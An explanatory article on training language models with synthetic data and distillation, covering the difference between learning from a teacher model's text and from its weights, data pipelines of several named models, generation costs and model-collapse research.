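# Training on the outputs of earlier language models, and what releasing model weights changes

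## What do synthetic data, distillation and open weights mean?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China build these programs by training them on enormous collections of writing. Most of that writing used to come from people, but a growing share now comes from earlier language models. Training data that a model has written, rewritten, graded or selected is called synthetic data. A company can train on the output of another company's model, since anyone with an account can collect a commercial model's answers. Some developers publish the model itself, as a file of numbers that anyone can download and run, while others sell only the answers. There is now a commercial and political argument about how much a rival can learn from the answers and how much more it would get from the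 file.

### From raw text to a working assistant

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model computes these probabilities using its architecture, which is its fixed design, and its weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. A model may have anywhere from millions of weights to more than a trillion, according to the university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

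Pretraining sets most of these numbers. The developer starts from random weights, shows the model a stretch of real text, compares its prediction with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights so that the true token would have been slightly more probable. This happens over trillions of tokens. In symbols, for a text of tokens $u_0, \dots, u_n$, training looks for the weights $\Theta$ that make

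$$\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

as large as possible, where $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the model can see. At the leading companies the process occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts. What comes out is a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

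Post-training turns the base model into something people want to use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example answers and trains the model to reproduce them, using the same next-token objective on far less text. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and the developer's software rewards the good ones. The reward may be based on an estimate of what people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, on a check that the answer is right or the code runs. Developers have also used reinforcement learning to get models to write out their working, called the reasoning trace, before the final answer.

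Either a person or another model can write the example answers for supervised fine-tuning. Another model can also grade attempts in reinforcement learning. But the model being trained has to produce the attempts itself, and this takes most of the computing power that reinforcement learning uses, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in the AI research newsletter Interconnects.

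### Two senses of distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The term has a strict sense and a loose sense, which require very different kinds of teacher output.

The strict sense of distillation comes from three researchers at Google, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted small models that could serve large numbers of users with little computation, and they noticed that the probabilities a large model gives to wrong answers carry information. A network that sorts photographs gives a probability to every category it knows. For a photograph of a BMW, the probability of "garbage truck" may be tiny but still many times larger than that of "carrot". A human label contains only the word "BMW". The large "teacher" model's full list of probabilities also records what BMWs resemble,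 so a small "student" model that learns to reproduce the list learns more from each example.

The difficulty is that the interesting probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this in the last step of the network, which converts a raw score $z_i$ for each category into a probability $q_i$:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

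The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Suppose the raw scores are 10 for BMW, 2 for garbage truck and −4 for carrot. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 99.97%, 0.03% and less than one in a million. At a temperature of 5 they become 79%, 16% and 5%. The order is the same, but the smaller probabilities are now large enough for the student to learn from. The teacher and student both use the high temperature during training, and the student returns to 1 afterwards.

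The method worked well on a standard test of reading handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 when it learned from the labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training material. After they corrected a single number that biased it against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

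Predicting the next token is the same kind of problem, with the vocabulary as the list of categories, so the method carries over to language models. At each position in a text the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The usual measure of mismatch, as set out in *KDFP* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

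where $p$ is the teacher's probability for token $x$ and $q$ the student's. It is zero only when the two lists agree. Now suppose that the student's developer can see the teacher's text and nothing else. The best available stand-in for $p$ puts all the probability on the one token the teacher wrote and none anywhere else. The sum then shrinks to $-\log q$ for that token, which is the ordinary objective of supervised fine-tuning. Distillation from text alone, as van Duijn and colleagues also conclude, is supervised fine-tuning with a model as the author of the examples. Kim and Rush had already trained students on whole sentences from a teacher in 2016, a step that *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) places beside the matching of probabilities as one of the two classical forms of the technique.

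"Distillation" is now commonly used in a loose sense. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, describes it as prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. A post in Interconnects favors the term "synthetic data" for this practice. The loose usage dates back to at least 2015, when the thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* applied the term to any transfer of knowledge "from a cumbersome model to a convenient model". The strict technique therefore needs a longer name, "distillation on probabilities".

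Synthetic data and distillation overlap but are not the same. When a model solves problems and is then trained on the solutions that pass a check, the data is synthetic but there is no separate teacher. Companies routinely distil their own models, so distillation does not imply that anyone has been wronged. Toner gives the example of Gemini Flash, a line of fast, cheap models that Google distils from larger Gemini models.

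The loose sense of "distillation" spread with chatbots. In 2023 researchers at Stanford built Alpaca, an early imitation of ChatGPT, by fine-tuning a small model from Meta on answers from an OpenAI model. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a strong reasoning model, and of smaller models distilled from it. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking reasoning traces from OpenAI's models. In 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation, and in September OpenAI accused one of them, Moonshot, of doing it on a wide scale, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

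### What an outsider can get hold of

Hinton and colleagues thought distillation had been held back by people's tendency to identify what a network knows with the values of its weights. They proposed thinking of that knowledge as "a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors", meaning what the network outputs for any given input. On this view, an outsider who questions a model collects samples of its knowledge without needing access to its weights. But the samples cover only the questions asked, and the model's owner decides how much of each answer to show.

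| What the outsider gets | Where this happens | What it offers someone training a student |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Closed models, through a chat window or an API | Example answers for supervised fine-tuning |
| Answers with reasoning traces | Open-weight reasoning models; a few closed ones, at times | The working as well as the result |
| Some token probabilities | Some APIs | A partial view of the alternatives to each token |
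| The weights | Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1 | Every probability and internal state, and the model itself to alter |
| The weights with training data and code | OLMo, Pythia | The recipe as well as the product |

An API is a paid interface through which a program sends text to a model and receives its answer. A model is closed if outsiders can reach it only through an API or its developer's own products. The reply may come from a larger system rather than a single model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists the hidden instructions, content filters, web search and other components that may come between the question and the reply.

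The upper rows of the table are not in strict order, because an API can return some probabilities and hide the reasoning. Google for a time showed users the reasoning traces of its Gemini models and then hid them. The post in Interconnects gives fear of distillation as the likely reason, though this is a guess. Some APIs report probabilities for the tokens the model produced. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since OpenAI's GPT-3 and AI21's Jurassic-1, both from the early 2020s, that gives the full list of probabilities or lets users look up a token of their choice. A rival working through an API therefore cannot do full distillation on probabilities.

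Weights remove the restriction, because anyone who has them and knows the architecture can compute the full list of probabilities for any input, look at the network's internal states and fine-tune the model without asking permission. Toner estimates that a leading model's weights fill a file of perhaps several terabytes. Whoever obtains that file has the model's capabilities without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are published, an asymmetry that *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats as a defining feature of managing open-weight models.

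Someone who has a model's weights still needs the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, needed at least 11 of Nvidia's H100 chips in its original precision. The chips alone cost about $300,000, and a less precise 8-bit version still needed eight of them. By contrast, a small model distilled from R1 could run on a personal computer.

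The file also doesn't reveal how its developer made the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that "open-source" is usually the wrong term because outsiders cannot reproduce a model from scratch without its training code and data. Most models with that label are open-weight, meaning that their developers release the weights but not the training code and data. Fully open models, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, include all three.

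### What counts as a comparable system

A claim that a rival has caught up with a leading model, or that open models are as good as closed ones, can mean three different things.

When one model is said to match another, this usually means that they score similarly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a known way of marking them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares R1 with OpenAI's o1 on this basis, finding similar performance "on a number of benchmarks". Benchmark comparisons are cheap to run, but they are also the ones in which a weaker model can most easily appear equal. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results often overstate how useful a system is in practice. With synthetic data, a teacher model may also have memorised benchmark questions from the web and may reproduce them, slightly altered, in the training data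 it writes. This raises the student's score without improving its ability.

A more demanding claim is that the two systems do equally well on work that no benchmark covers, such as work involving unfamiliar software, unusual problems or rarely needed facts. We call this the practical test. It matters especially for distillation because, as van Duijn and colleagues note, a student can pick up its teacher's style while being less accurate about facts, and ordinary use may not show the difference.

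The successor test is whether the people who have the system could build the next, better one. It tests the developer, and the system is only part of what they need. Toner separates a model from the algorithms, data and hardware that produce it, and places distillation mainly under data. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who trained a Chinese model on answers from o1 warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers dependent on the breakthroughs of others, according to the Reuters investigation *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times.

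Under these tests, the argument over open release depends on two questions. The first is whether developers need released weights, or whether they can use the leading models' outputs alone to match those models' scores, match them in practice, or build something better. The answer may well differ from test to test, since a company could match a leader's scores by training on its outputs alone and still have to wait for the leader's next model before it could improve its own.

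Anyone who downloads a model's weights and can afford the chips to run them has the same model, and so the same benchmark scores, immediately. The practical test is nearly as easy to pass, although users of a closed product also benefit from search tools and other software that a download may not include. The successor test is harder. Downloading a model also doesn't change how close it was to the frontier, the best available at the time, when it was released.

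## How are one model's outputs turned into training data for the next?

Model outputs make poor training data until they are filtered. The process is much the same whether the outputs come from a developer's own model, a rival's API or a downloaded model. The developer chooses prompts, has a model respond, discards bad responses, removes near-duplicates, mixes what remains with other data, and trains the next model on the result. Finding sufficiently varied prompts and deciding which responses to keep are harder than generating the responses.

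### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

In 2022 the usual way to get example answers for supervised fine-tuning was to pay people to write them. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) instead used GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, to write most of them. It began with a pool of 175 handwritten tasks. Each round's prompt listed eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and GPT-3 continued the list. GPT-3 then wrote an example input and output for each new instruction. A filter dropped any instruction whose wording overlapped too much with one already in the pool, and the rest joined the pool for the next round.

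The process produced about 52,000 instructions and 82,000 examples, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on this data, which the model itself had generated. In a sample of 200 examples, only 54% were valid in every part. Fine-tuning still raised GPT-3's score on a standard test of following unseen instructions by 33 percentage points.

To build Alpaca, an imitation of ChatGPT, a Stanford group used the same 175 seed tasks but a different teacher model, an OpenAI model that already followed instructions well. The group paid less than $500 for the 52,000 examples it generated. Fine-tuning the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 billion weights, took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100.

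### The same steps at a larger scale

The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi published a much larger version of this routine in November 2026, with its six fully open K2-Horizon models. The name is unrelated to Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that is discussed below. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report released with the models, describes every data pipeline, which even open releases rarely do.

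The institute had 250 million mathematics problems but no comparable stock of programming problems, so it needed a model to write them. A model given the same request repeatedly writes much the same problem, so each request combined one of 1,304 algorithms, a random snippet of real code, and a set of what the team calls "diversity knobs", which set details such as the difficulty, the field of application and how vaguely the imaginary user speaks. The knobs alone allow 50 million combinations. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote 259 million tasks this way. Tasks about the same algorithm share, on average, only 1% of their five-word sequences. However, GPT-OSS ended 73% of the tasks by wishing the reader good luck, often with a rocket emoji, and the team had to remove these endings.

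GPT-OSS and Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, then wrote solutions, including their reasoning traces. The team did not check most of them. It compared no mathematical answers with a reference and ran none of the generated code. The team argued that each token in a document separately trains the model to predict what should follow the text before it. A solution that contains "2+2=5" has one wrong token and perhaps thousands of correct ones, so discarding the whole document would waste the correct ones. The team did remove faults that affect many tokens at once, such as truncated text and endless loops.

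A simple filter can have unexpected effects. One rule dropped mathematical solutions longer than 15,500 tokens. Most of these were for questions about whether a large number was prime or what its prime factors were, though the team had expected them to be for the hardest problems. Such questions made up 4% of the collection but 70% of GPT-OSS's attempts that exceeded the limit.

Removing exact duplicates is easy, but a corpus can be repetitive without containing any. One team measured this repetition with a file compressor, which shrinks repetitive text more, and compared the compression ratio of synthetic text with that of ordinary web pages. The output of an early version of one pipeline compressed much more than natural text, but the final version's output compressed nearly the same amount.

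The team chose the mix of training data last, and small experiments were a poor guide to it. Synthetic mathematics helps small models quickly and then stops helping, while web text becomes more useful as models grow. The team projected that the mix that did best in trials on models with 1.5 billion weights would be the worst of three candidates at 32 billion. However, the projected gap was only about two points on an average of benchmarks, and the team concluded that new and varied data mattered more than the exact proportions.

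After that, training is ordinary next-token prediction on plain documents, each containing a problem, its reasoning trace and the answer. The layout needs to vary, because tens of millions of conversations in a single template would make that template one of the most common patterns in the data. The team used 21 sets of speaker labels and several other formats, including an interview and a screenplay.

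### Rewriting web pages

Developers started writing pretraining text because the natural supply was falling behind. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) expresses the shortage as a ratio,

$$\alpha = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{org}}|}{D^*(C)},$$

where $|\mathcal{D}_{\text{org}}|$ is the amount of usable human text and $D^*(C)$ the amount that would make best use of a computing budget $C$. While $\alpha$ was above 1, computing power was the limit. For the next frontier models the paper puts it at around 10%. A developer can make up the difference by showing a model the same text repeatedly, but the benefit fades after a few passes.

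One method is to have a model rephrase existing text, which repeats the content in different words. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) used a small open-weight model, Mistral-7B, to rewrite web pages in several styles, including encyclopedia articles and questions and answers. They reported that training on the rewrites and the originals together made pretraining about three times faster. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, developed the idea into a system called BeyondWeb in 2025. By its own figures, training was up to 7.7 times faster than on ordinary web text.

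DatologyAI later used the approach for Trinity Large, an open-weight model from Arcee AI. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), DatologyAI's software selected good web pages and turned them into question-and-answer pairs, gave them a more instructive tone, or reorganised them to pack in more information. This produced about 6.5 trillion tokens of English web text, plus roughly a trillion in other languages. Source code gets similar treatment, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists summaries, tests, code reviews and translations between programming languages among the material derived from real code.

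*Kimi K2* (2025) describes how Moonshot used a model to rewrite training text. Its software splits a long document into pieces of about 256 tokens, has a model rewrite each piece with the preceding text in view, joins the results, and checks that the meaning has survived. Moonshot trained an early version of Kimi K2 on encyclopedia text in three ways, each with ten exposures to the content. It then compared the results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

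| Training text | Passes | Correct on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| The original text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten different rewritten versions | 1 | 28.94% |

The rewrites contained no new facts, so the extra five points must come from how well the model absorbed the old ones. Most of the gain came with the first rewrite, and in the full training run Moonshot rewrote each collection at most twice. Because the rewriting model doesn't have to add facts, it doesn't have to be a strong one. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models and found that rewriters much larger than about 8 billion weights did not necessarily produce better data. A developer can therefore use a modest open-weight model instead of a rival's best one.

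### Textbooks written to order

A model can also write training text from scratch. Gunasekar and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, trained Microsoft's phi-1, a small programming model, on about 7 billion tokens, a tiny corpus for the time. Nearly a billion of these were textbook passages and exercises written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the rest was web code selected for its educational value. The researchers varied the topic and intended reader to keep the passages from resembling one another. Microsoft continued this approach, and by phi-4, in late 2024, synthetic text made up about 40% of the pretraining data.

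Here the facts come from the teacher's memory, so its mistakes and gaps pass to the student. The K2-Horizon team reduced this risk by giving the model source documents to write from. It built a search engine over 994 million web documents, had a model write about 6 million questions, and retrieved eight documents for each. GPT-OSS then used those documents to write a text of a specified kind, such as a legal memorandum, a lesson plan or an argument from first principles. Most of the content therefore comes from the web, although the form is invented. This process produced 1.1 billion documents containing 3.2 trillion tokens.

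### Reasoning traces that reach the right answer

Post-training data sets are much smaller, and most developers do check the outputs in them. Mathematics and programming problems suit this because software can mark the answers. The developer has the teacher model attempt each problem several times and keeps only the correct attempts. DeepSeek made about 600,000 reasoning examples for R1 this way.

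The K2-Horizon team applied the same principle to instructions that software can check, such as "use the letter z 32 times" or "write five paragraphs". It wrote a small checking program for each of 37 kinds of requirement and kept only the answers that met every requirement, which left 8.6 million documents. This kind of checking is exact and takes little compute, but it covers only what a program can test. It also checks only the final result, so a trace that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning passes.

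The cost is easy to estimate. Take 200,000 problems and four attempts at each, with 10,000 tokens per attempt. This length is realistic, since the median K2-Horizon programming solution ran to 8,600 tokens. The total is

$$200{,}000 \times 4 \times 10{,}000 = 8 \text{ billion tokens}.$$

If each attempt succeeds half the time, independently of the others, the chance that all four fail is $0.5^4 = 6.25\%$. So 93.75% of the problems, or 187,500, yield at least one usable answer. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) gives API prices for July 2026, which can be used to calculate the bill.

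| Teacher | Price per million output tokens | 8 billion tokens | Per problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable (Anthropic) | $50 | $400,000 | $2.13 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | $15 | $120,000 | $0.64 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | $4.40 | $35,200 | $0.19 |
| DeepSeek V4 | $0.87 | $6,960 | $0.04 |

The table leaves out the cost of the prompts, which is small. A closed developer may hide or summarise the teacher's reasoning trace, so a buyer at the top of the table could pay for the full trace and receive only part of it.

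The independence assumption is unrealistic because a teacher solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never. If it always solved half of the problems and never solved the rest, half of all attempts would still succeed, but the yield would drop from 93.75% to 50%. The missing problems would be the hard ones, which the student most needs. Extra attempts don't help with those, but a better teacher does, which is one reason to pay Fable's price.

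Even so, these are small sums for a company that trains large models. The example would supply 8 billion tokens before filtering, while the supervised fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's fully open model, has 20 billion, according to Interconnects. But generating ten trillion tokens for pretraining would cost $8.7 million at DeepSeek's price and $150 million at Kimi K3's, so developers who work at that scale tend to run a smaller open-weight model on their own chips.

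### Simulated tool use

Companies now want models that act as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps by searching, editing files or operating other software. The web has few records of anyone doing this in a form a model could learn from. Letting an untrained agent use real bank accounts and booking systems would be slow and expensive, and would raise privacy problems. Moonshot therefore simulated nearly everything in the agent training for *Kimi K2*.

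The team first collected more than 3,000 real tools from the code-sharing site GitHub and had models invent over 20,000 more, starting from broad fields such as financial trading and robot control. It then created thousands of agents by pairing different sets of tools with different standing instructions. For each agent, a model wrote tasks and a rubric listing the criteria for success.

In the simulation, one model plays a user with a particular personality and way of talking. The agent replies and calls tools. A simulator stands in for the tools and keeps track of changes, so that a file the agent deletes stays deleted. It also randomly makes some calls fail or only partly succeed. After each episode, another model checks the record against the rubric, and the team keeps only the episodes that meet it. This produces tens of thousands of demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning.

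A simulated tool does what the simulating model predicts a real one would do, and the prediction may be wrong. Moonshot acknowledges this limit and used real computing environments for programming, where the code either passes its tests or fails.

### Models as graders and as writers of tasks

In reinforcement learning the student makes its own attempts, but another model can set the tasks and score the results.

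In *Kimi K2* the scoring depends on the task. Programs check the length of an answer, and unit tests check code. When a requirement takes some judgement, a model decides whether the answer meets it, and a separate check catches answers that claim to meet it but don't. A specially trained model checks answers sentence by sentence and flags factual statements that the supplied material doesn't support. For creative writing and open-ended questions, Kimi K2 grades itself. It writes several answers and compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics, and the resulting ranking becomes the reward. To keep its judgements from drifting, the team continued to train it as a grader on problems with checkable answers.

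Models also write tasks for the student. Moonshot fine-tuned one to write instructions that target the student's known weaknesses. For safety training, one model writes requests meant to trick the student into harmful answers, the student responds, and a judge decides whether the trick worked.

A teacher model's grade is much shorter than a worked solution, but it still passes the teacher's judgement on to the student. Anthropic reported that the DeepSeek accounts it accused of distillation had used Claude partly to grade answers against rubrics, as Interconnects noted.

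Model graders make errors that are hard to spot. The K2-Horizon team simulated 8.1 million tutoring conversations in which one copy of GPT-OSS solved problems and another, which had the answer, commented on each attempt. When the team told the tutor to reason less, the average conversation grew from fewer than two student turns to about three. Either the student made more mistakes or the tutor failed to recognise correct work, but the team did not check which.

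### Teachers from inside the laboratory

Companies often train new models on the outputs of their own earlier ones. To draft example answers for Kimi K2, Moonshot used K2's predecessor, K1.5, and unreleased in-house models specialised by subject. People and other models then judged the drafts. DeepSeek's 600,000 examples for R1 came from an intermediate version of the model, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning but wrote messily, often mixing languages. DeepSeek kept the correct, readable outputs, added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, and trained the final model on the combined set, starting again from the base model.

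Moonshot took this further with its next model. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and programming tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on the release, Moonshot trained nine teachers, one for each combination of three fields and three effort levels, and then distilled them into a single model. Study notes by Diogenes / Oratis, also titled *Kimi K3*, identify the method as on-policy distillation, in which the student generates text and the teachers score each token. This requires the teachers' probabilities, which Moonshot had because the teachers were its own models. K2-Horizon's largest model also began with specialists, but the institute combined its five by merging their weights, which takes a few minutes.

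A company can keep its best teacher model private for as long as it likes. One of the people who worked on Olmo 3 writes in the Interconnects post that the frontier laboratories have internal-only models for generating synthetic data. He also believes that Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. He is an informed outsider, and Anthropic has not published the details. If he is right, rivals who train on the answers of public models are learning from weaker teachers than the laboratories use themselves.

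Companies without a strong model of their own have to generate training data with someone else's. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, Gordon reported. Developers also share text through public data sets. K2-Horizon's training data includes several trillion tokens from collections that the chipmaker Nvidia published, and about three quarters of the web text in those collections is synthetic.

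### How much of the data is synthetic

Few companies publish what proportion of their training data is model-generated. Those that do are mostly smaller developers committed to openness, so their figures may not be typical of the frontier laboratories.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Synthetic text |
|---|---|---|
| K2-V2 (2025) | About 12 trillion | About 950 billion words |
| Trinity Large (February 2026) | 17 trillion, from a mix of 20 trillion | More than 8 trillion tokens generated |
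| K2-Horizon (November 2026) | 22 trillion for four of the six models | About 10 trillion tokens |

The models in the first and last rows come from the same institute, about a year apart. *K2-V2* (2025) describes its team as conservative about synthetic text in pretraining. Apart from what its code and mathematics collections may contain, the team used one large synthetic set, made up of question-and-answer pairs that Mistral-7B wrote from web documents. At about 1.3 tokens per word, that set comes to about 1.2 trillion tokens, or a tenth of the total. The synthetic share is about 45% for K2-Horizon and roughly 40% for Trinity Large, assuming that all the text generated for Trinity Large went into the mix.

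The Olmo 3 figure of 20 billion tokens is for post-training, so it doesn't belong in the table. Interconnects puts the computing used for Olmo 3's synthetic data at millions of chip-hours, on a government supercomputer and donated cloud time. *It's All Training* (2026) goes furthest, proposing a fully synthetic recipe.

### Does training on model output ruin models?

The best-known objection to training models on earlier models' outputs is that it can cause model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on encyclopedia text, used it to generate a data set of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. Quality fell with each generation. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails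 of different colours.

Rare facts and phrasings can disappear when each model is trained on a sample of the previous model's outputs. Suppose something appears once in every thousand sentences of real text, and a model that matches this rate produces a thousand sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. The next model then has no example to learn from and will hardly ever produce it. Other rare facts and phrasings are lost the same way in each later round, and each model adds its own mistakes to those it learned from the previous one.

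Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that nobody trains this way. Developers keep the old data and add to it. A toy version of their argument needs only an average. Let each generation estimate one number from a batch of samples, and let $v$ be the variance of the error that one batch introduces. If every generation sees only its predecessor's output, the errors pile up, and after $t$ generations the variance is $tv$. Now suppose that each generation trains on all the batches so far, including the original real one. The newest batch is then only one part in $i$ of the data for generation $i$, so its error counts for $1/i$ as much and adds only $v/i^2$ to the variance:

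$$v\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{t^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v \approx 1.65\,v.$$

After ten generations the variance is $10v$ in the first case and $1.55v$ in the second. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same pattern for linear regression and observed it in small language models and in models that generate images and molecules. Shumailov and colleagues had also seen a sign of this pattern, since quality dropped only slightly when they kept 10% of the original data in every round.

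The reply assumes that the training set can grow forever. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when data accumulates but each model is trained on only a fixed amount of it. Quality declined slowly and did not collapse as it had in the original experiment.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proves, for a simple class of models, that even a very small fraction of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Estimating an average shows why. If a fraction $p$ of the data is off by a fixed amount $\delta$, the estimate will be off by $p\delta$ however much data there is, because random errors cancel out in a large data set but systematic ones don't. "Collapse" here only means that the model stops getting better, but that is still a serious matter for companies whose strategy is to keep adding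 data.

In these terms, mixing in real text lowers $p$, and checking synthetic examples lowers $\delta$. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues found in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) that even an imperfect check could prevent the decline. A program that checks examples by running code or comparing answers with known ones adds information the teacher did not have. Starting from real documents also keeps $\delta$ down, and the *K2-V2* team gives this as its condition for synthetic data to work. In line with this, Kang and colleagues found in a large comparison that rewritten web text caused no deterioration at the scales they studied, whereas mixtures with textbook-style text written from scratch showed the pattern that collapse theory predicts. Their best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%, though this is an average over much smaller models than Trinity Large or K2-Horizon.

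Real training runs are therefore very different from the jackrabbit experiment. K2-Horizon and Trinity Large each kept trillions of tokens of human text, and each is one or two steps removed from it, while Shumailov and colleagues went through nine steps. The K2-Horizon team uses the word "collapse" for a different fault, in which synthetic text falls into a few repetitive patterns within a single round, and its compression test is aimed at that fault.

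Its decision to leave most solutions unchecked is more open to the objection. The team treats wrong tokens as "ordinary label noise", which is reasonable if the mistakes are scattered. But if GPT-OSS makes the same mistake on every problem of a certain kind, a model trained on 250 million problems will learn that mistake thoroughly. A grader from the same family may well share the mistake and so fail to catch it.

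## What can a student learn from text alone, and what needs the teacher's weights?

Most of the training data described so far is text, and anyone with an account can buy it. But when Moonshot distilled nine specialist teachers into Kimi K3, the student wrote text and the teachers scored each token of it. Closed models' APIs don't offer such scores. How much a student loses when its developer has only the teacher's text depends on how much information each token of that text carries, and on whether anything corrects the student's own writing.

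### Three training objectives

At every position in a text, the teacher gives each token $x$ in the vocabulary a probability $p(x)$ of coming next, and the student gives it a probability $q(x)$. Training adjusts the student's weights to minimize a number called the loss. The three main ways of distilling a language model use different losses.

With text alone, the loss is the cross-entropy on what the teacher wrote. If the teacher's text consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, then

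$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the prompt plus everything the teacher wrote before position $t$. A term is small when the student gave the teacher's token a high probability.

A developer who has the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match the whole list. The loss at each position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the introduction, here called the forward KL, usually with Hinton's temperature $T$:

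$$L_{\text{forward}} = T^2 \sum_x p_T(x) \log \frac{p_T(x)}{q_T(x)}.$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and $p_T$ and $q_T$ are the two lists after softening at temperature $T$. Hinton and colleagues added the factor $T^2$ because softening shrinks the training signal by about that much. Without it, raising the temperature would also reduce the weight of distillation relative to any other training objective. They usually included a small term for the correct answer, because a small model can't match a large one exactly and it helps if its errors lean towards the truth.

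In on-policy distillation the student writes the text, and the loss at each position is the reverse KL:

$$L_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The student's probabilities now do the weighting, and both lists are predictions of how the student's own text continues.

### A vocabulary of three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C. At some position the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the forward KL is

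$$0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.2355 - 0.0811 - 0.0693 \approx 0.085$$

and the reverse KL is

$$0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.2} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.1} \approx -0.1682 + 0.1216 + 0.1386 \approx 0.092.$$

Both are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

A developer with the teacher's weights can see the probabilities the teacher gives all three letters, while a developer with a sample of its text sees only one letter, which is A seven times out of ten. Each training step changes the student's raw score for every token in proportion to a target minus the student's current probability for that token. The target is the teacher's probability if the developer has the weights, but with only text it is 1 for the token that appears and 0 for the others.

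| What the developer has | Nudge to A | Nudge to B | Nudge to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's three probabilities | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Text containing A (70% of samples) | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Text containing B (20%) | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Text containing C (10%) | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Average over many samples of text | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

On average, the student learns the same thing from text as from the full list. But three times out of ten, the sample lowers the student's score for A, which is already too low. Estimating a probability of 0.1 to within about 0.01 takes some 900 samples of the same position ($0.1 \times 0.9 / 0.01^2$), and a developer normally gets one. Training on text still works because similar positions appear in many documents and the errors partly cancel, but it takes a lot of text. DeepSeek's V4 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens,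 so the weights give about 128,000 numbers at each position, while a sample gives one token.

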